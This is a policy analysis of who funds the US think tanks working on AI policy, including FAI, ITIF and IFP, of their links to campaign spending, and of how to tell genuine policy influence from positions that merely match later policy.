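Revenue at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) rose from about $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025, according to unaudited figures in *FAI’s 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). Foundations and other nonprofits gave 56 percent of the 2025 total, industry and venture capital 31 percent, and individuals 13 percent. The industry and venture capital share was about $6.2 million, more than FAI's total revenue in 2024.

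Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *The Foundation For American Innovation* show that the foundation's (FAI's) revenue fell from $4.4 million in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2023, then recovered to $5.1 million in 2024. Revenue rose sharply in the year Trump returned to office, when FAI had both a team working on AI and allies in the new administration.

More than 150 donors gave in 2025. The median gift was $25,000 and the average was $145,000, so a few donors gave far more than the rest. The half who gave least contributed less than a tenth of the total.

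FAI names many of its supporters but not its individual donors, and it doesn't publish how much each supporter gave. Some of the named foundations, such as DonorsTrust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pass on money from other people, who may never be named. FAI refuses gifts from foreign governments and from companies with substantial ties to China and other adversaries.

Not all of this money pays for work on AI. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records a two-year, $1.7 million grant for a project on the future of the federal government, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* lists its support under work on Congress. Two other supporters, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are major funders of AI safety research. FAI takes money both from Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders spend heavily to oppose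 AI regulation, and from people who fund arguments for regulation.

### ITIF, IFP and the other five

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists 61 donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Of these, 55 are companies or trade associations, five are foundations and one is anonymous. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with drug companies, railroads and film studios. Impala's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* lists ITIF's 2025 budget as around $6.9 million but doesn't show how much of that came from AI companies.

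The Institute for Progress (IFP) accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments, according to its *Team* page. Its largest known backer is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* lists a first grant of $2.2 million in October 2021, and its *Institute for Progress General Support* lists three more totaling $9.3 million over three years. Those three grants average $3.1 million a year, about 60 percent of what FAI raised in 2024. Open Philanthropy made these grants from its innovation policy budget, not its AI risk program.

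According to the EA Forum's *Institute for Progress*, other early money came from Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and from Emergent Ventures, a grant program at Mercatus. The page also lists funding from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and $480,000 from the Future Fund, which he financed.

| | FAI | ITIF | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About $20 million in revenue, 2025 | About $6.9 million budget, 2025 | $3.1 million a year from its largest known backer |
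| Corporate money | 31 percent, including venture capital | Yes, share undisclosed | None |
| Donors it names | Many foundations and companies | Nearly all above $10,000 | Main foundations |
| Amount from each donor | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Open Philanthropy publishes its own grants |

A charity's tax return gives its income, its spending and its leaders' pay, but the public version leaves out most donors' names. Anyone can therefore look up roughly how large Cato, Mercatus, R Street, AEI or the Abundance Institute is. They can learn how much each gets from AI companies only from what it or its donors choose to publish. It would be unfair to assume that all five have the same mix of donors as FAI or ITIF.

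### Does the money shape the views?

Critics on both sides of the AI debate accuse their opponents of serving their donors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes this accusation against the safety side. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined the Biden White House and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan then helped restrict chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged Trump to keep.

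Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

The same defense applies to the other side, since neither Adam Thierer nor Dean Ball needed to be paid to hold his views. Thierer published *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Ball was criticizing SB 1047 at Mercatus before he joined FAI.

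But donors can change a debate by funding people who already agree with them. An organization whose income quadruples can hire more researchers, hold more dinners and answer more reporters, while a scholar whose ideas appeal to no rich donor works alone. There is much better evidence for this kind of influence than for corruption, which is a more serious charge.

FAI and IFP both signed a brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon. Anthropic is one of FAI's corporate supporters, so FAI's signature alone might suggest donor influence. But IFP takes no corporate money, which shows that a group could take this position without funding from Anthropic.

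Donor influence is harder to judge in ITIF's opposition to chip export controls. Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments and the Semiconductor Industry Association all fund ITIF and have an interest in selling chips abroad. But the position also follows from ITIF's belief that sales fund research, and it conflicts with the position of Anthropic, another donor. If ITIF published how much each donor gives, readers could at least see whether the chip companies give much more than Anthropic.

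A think tank that refuses corporate donations can still have ties to industry. IFP supports export controls, as Anthropic does, and Moskovitz's fortune helped fund IFP. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer has a personal stake in those shares, but the charity still gains if it keeps them and Anthropic does well.

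### Campaign money and lobbying affiliates

Election campaigns involve far larger sums. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, has raised at least $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the AI company Perplexity, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. By the end of 2025, the super PAC had given $500,000 to Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

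In March 2026 a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House started the Innovation Council, which planned to spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda in the midterms. The group backed by Andreessen and Brockman had already pledged more than $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Together the two amounts were about ten times FAI's 2025 revenue.

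The safety side has its own campaign network, Public First, whose 501(c)(4) arm has disclosed only one donor, Anthropic. Public First and Leading the Future sometimes support the same candidate. In June 2026, both planned to spend money supporting Representative Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, according to Transformer.

The eight think tanks did none of this spending, but they share some donors with the campaign groups. Andreessen Horowitz supports FAI, and Anthropic supports FAI and ITIF. A think tank shouldn't be blamed for everything a shared donor pays for. For instance, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm admitted to fake Twitter accounts, including one that posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. It called them parody accounts run by a vendor. OpenAI, another FAI supporter, said it didn't direct the super PAC and that advocates shouldn't use such tactics.

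FAI Action, which lobbies on energy and AI, is much closer to its parent. Representative Josh Harder, a Democrat, spoke at its launch party, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026). Harder had just introduced the FREEDOM Act, a bill to make permits more predictable, and FAI says its work contributed to the bill. IFP has a similarly named body, IFP Action, and recent tax filings list Caleb Watney as co-chief executive of both, according to Siviq's *Caleb Watney*. Finding out what a think tank spends on politics therefore requires checking two sets of accounts.

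### What would count as influence

A think tank that wants credit for a policy should be able to show that it proposed something similar first, preferably in writing and in some detail. It should also be able to show that it had a way to reach the people who made the decision, and that they adopted the idea rather than just discussing it. The hardest part is showing that the policy would otherwise have failed or looked different.

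A match between a think tank's recommendations and later policy is weak evidence of influence on its own, because think tanks recommend so many things. Suppose an organization makes 200 recommendations a year, and the government would have adopted a tenth of them anyway because of events or pressure from companies and other advocates. The organization could truthfully list 20 adopted recommendations without having caused any of the adoptions. A fair count would also include the recommendations that officials ignored.

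Evidence of access is easier to find than evidence of influence. Michael Kratsios, who now runs the White House science office that employed Ball, was an unpaid member of FAI's board in 2023 and 2024, according to ProPublica. FAI therefore had a tie to the office's leader before Ball worked there. That tie makes FAI's influence on the AI Action Plan more plausible, but it doesn't show that any sentence in the plan came from FAI.

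Think tanks may have the most influence on issues that few others are following. IFP prefers neglected issues and says it aims for "counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that wouldn't have happened without it, which is the right standard. One good memo might decide the outcome on an obscure visa rule, but a think tank is only one voice on preemption, alongside companies, governors and the president.

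Showing that a think tank stopped a policy is even harder. Nearly all of the eight organizations oppose a licensing law for AI models, and Congress has never passed one. But Congress has passed hardly any AI laws, so licensing might have failed without their opposition.

### FAI's list of policies

The Foundation for American Innovation told supporters in its *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* that its scholars had "helped shape federal law, executive orders, and state legislation". Its mid-2026 letter gives examples but introduces them more cautiously, as policies its scholars had "engaged on".

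The letter lists about 20 developments. For most, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) says only that the policy "reflects", "follows" or "aligns with" something its staff had recommended. Only four entries describe FAI staff working on the measure itself: the FREEDOM Act, the end of New Jersey's moratorium on nuclear power, the bill against AI model theft, and state websites that track permits. Of these, only the model theft bill is mainly about AI.

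The table applies the test to the main AI claims in the letter. It adds the permit websites and Thierer's moratorium for comparison.

| Policy | Evidence of influence | Other explanations and limits |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium on state AI laws | Thierer proposed it first and sent it to the committee | AI companies also wanted preemption; the Senate removed it 99 to 1 |
| Justice Department's case against Colorado | Ball had named Colorado's law as a leading target | Trump had already ordered lawsuits, and xAI sued first |
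| June 2026 order on frontier models | Ball had argued for voluntary testing | Ball opposed the order itself |
| CAISI's agreements with three more labs | Ball had called for them | OpenAI and Anthropic already took part |
| Great American AI Act | Its structure resembles Ball's draft | Many duties come from California's SB 53; Congress hasn't passed it |
| Bill against AI model theft | Daniel King advised on the wording | The committee was unanimous, so it might have advanced anyway |
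| State permit websites | Tennessee and New Jersey adopted large parts of FAI's design | FAI is the source for how much they adopted |

The permit websites are the best evidence of FAI's influence. FAI had a detailed design, its researcher Sam Roland worked with the states, and the result closely matched the proposal. Tennessee's agencies built the system directly, while New Jersey acted through an executive order and opened a pilot for up to ten projects. Few people campaign about permit websites, so without FAI the states would probably have built something different or nothing.

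The claim about the June order is the weakest, because Ball called the order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" inside the administration and a loss for those who wanted AI to move faster. If an organization can list a policy as a success when its own leading expert on the subject calls it a mistake, outsiders can infer very little about its influence from a match between its positions and policy.

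FAI and IFP published their open letter on DNA screening in June 2026, too late to explain why Senator Cotton introduced his bill, which he had done by the end of March. The letter could still help the bill pass. FAI's Josh Wentzel was working on DNA screening proposals before Cotton introduced the bill, so his work is a more plausible contribution.

### Public opinion and the turn toward security

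Public opinion limits what these organizations can achieve. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

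The 91 percent figure is less damaging to the free-market side than it looks, since "guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety report to a ban. Ball himself has called for guardrails against catastrophic risk. The distrust of company leaders is probably a bigger problem, because it gives voters a reason to discount organizations those companies support. US support for building AI data centers was also the lowest among 15 large economies, at 26 percent, according to Transformer.

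The administration's actions in 2026 also showed the limits of access. Shortly before the June order, Londono of Cato wrote an opinion article urging Trump's officials to keep their light-touch approach to AI. He warned that if they backtracked now, they would probably regulate even more harshly when stronger models arrived. Within weeks, they signed the order and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

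The free-market side lost despite having sympathetic officials, years of published arguments and a president who agreed with much of what it said. Officials evidently worried more about what the new models could do to banks and power grids than about regulating too early. This suggests that these organizations have the most influence when there have been no recent scares.

### How R Street and Cato read the new Congress

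Voters gave Democrats both chambers in November despite pledges of more than $200 million. The money wasn't necessarily wasted, since the groups also backed particular candidates and AI was seldom the main issue. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Investors seemed to expect the result to be expensive for the industry, though share prices can fall for many reasons at once.

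R Street's scholars mostly expect AI policy to get worse. Thierer predicts new state laws, mainly on chatbots, deepfakes and pricing algorithms, with robots as a new subject. He thinks small companies that build applications will suffer most, and he worries about open-source AI. In the same R Street Institute article, his colleague Nicholas Thielman expects Democrats to push "AI New Deal" bills with job training and higher unemployment benefits. Thielman objects that there is no clear evidence yet that AI has affected the labor market, and he would rather have states recognize each other's occupational licenses.

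Londono, at Cato, sees more of an opening because he thinks a veto threat could push Congress toward a lighter bill. Londono (2026) set out his main condition a month before the election in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, arguing that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws. Cantwell may well chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January, which would make her views on preemption matter more.

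Thierer's forecast that Congress will pass no comprehensive AI law seems more likely to come true. Trump can probably block a strict federal law, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats can block any bill that preempts state laws without offering enough in return. If both do, the state laws stay in force, an outcome much more acceptable to supporters of regulation than to R Street or Cato.

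Londono has some reason for hope, though, because Democrats want different things. Before the election, Representative Sam Liccardo of California argued in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, published by his office, that Democrats should resist calls to slow AI down and instead use the boom in AI infrastructure to deal with lost jobs and rising utility bills. The free-market groups would prefer easier terms, since his involve new federal programs of the kind Thielman opposes. FAI and IFP may find them easier to accept, because both already want government to help build the power supply. FAI has also worked with Harder on permits, though its main training program for future officials is still for conservatives.
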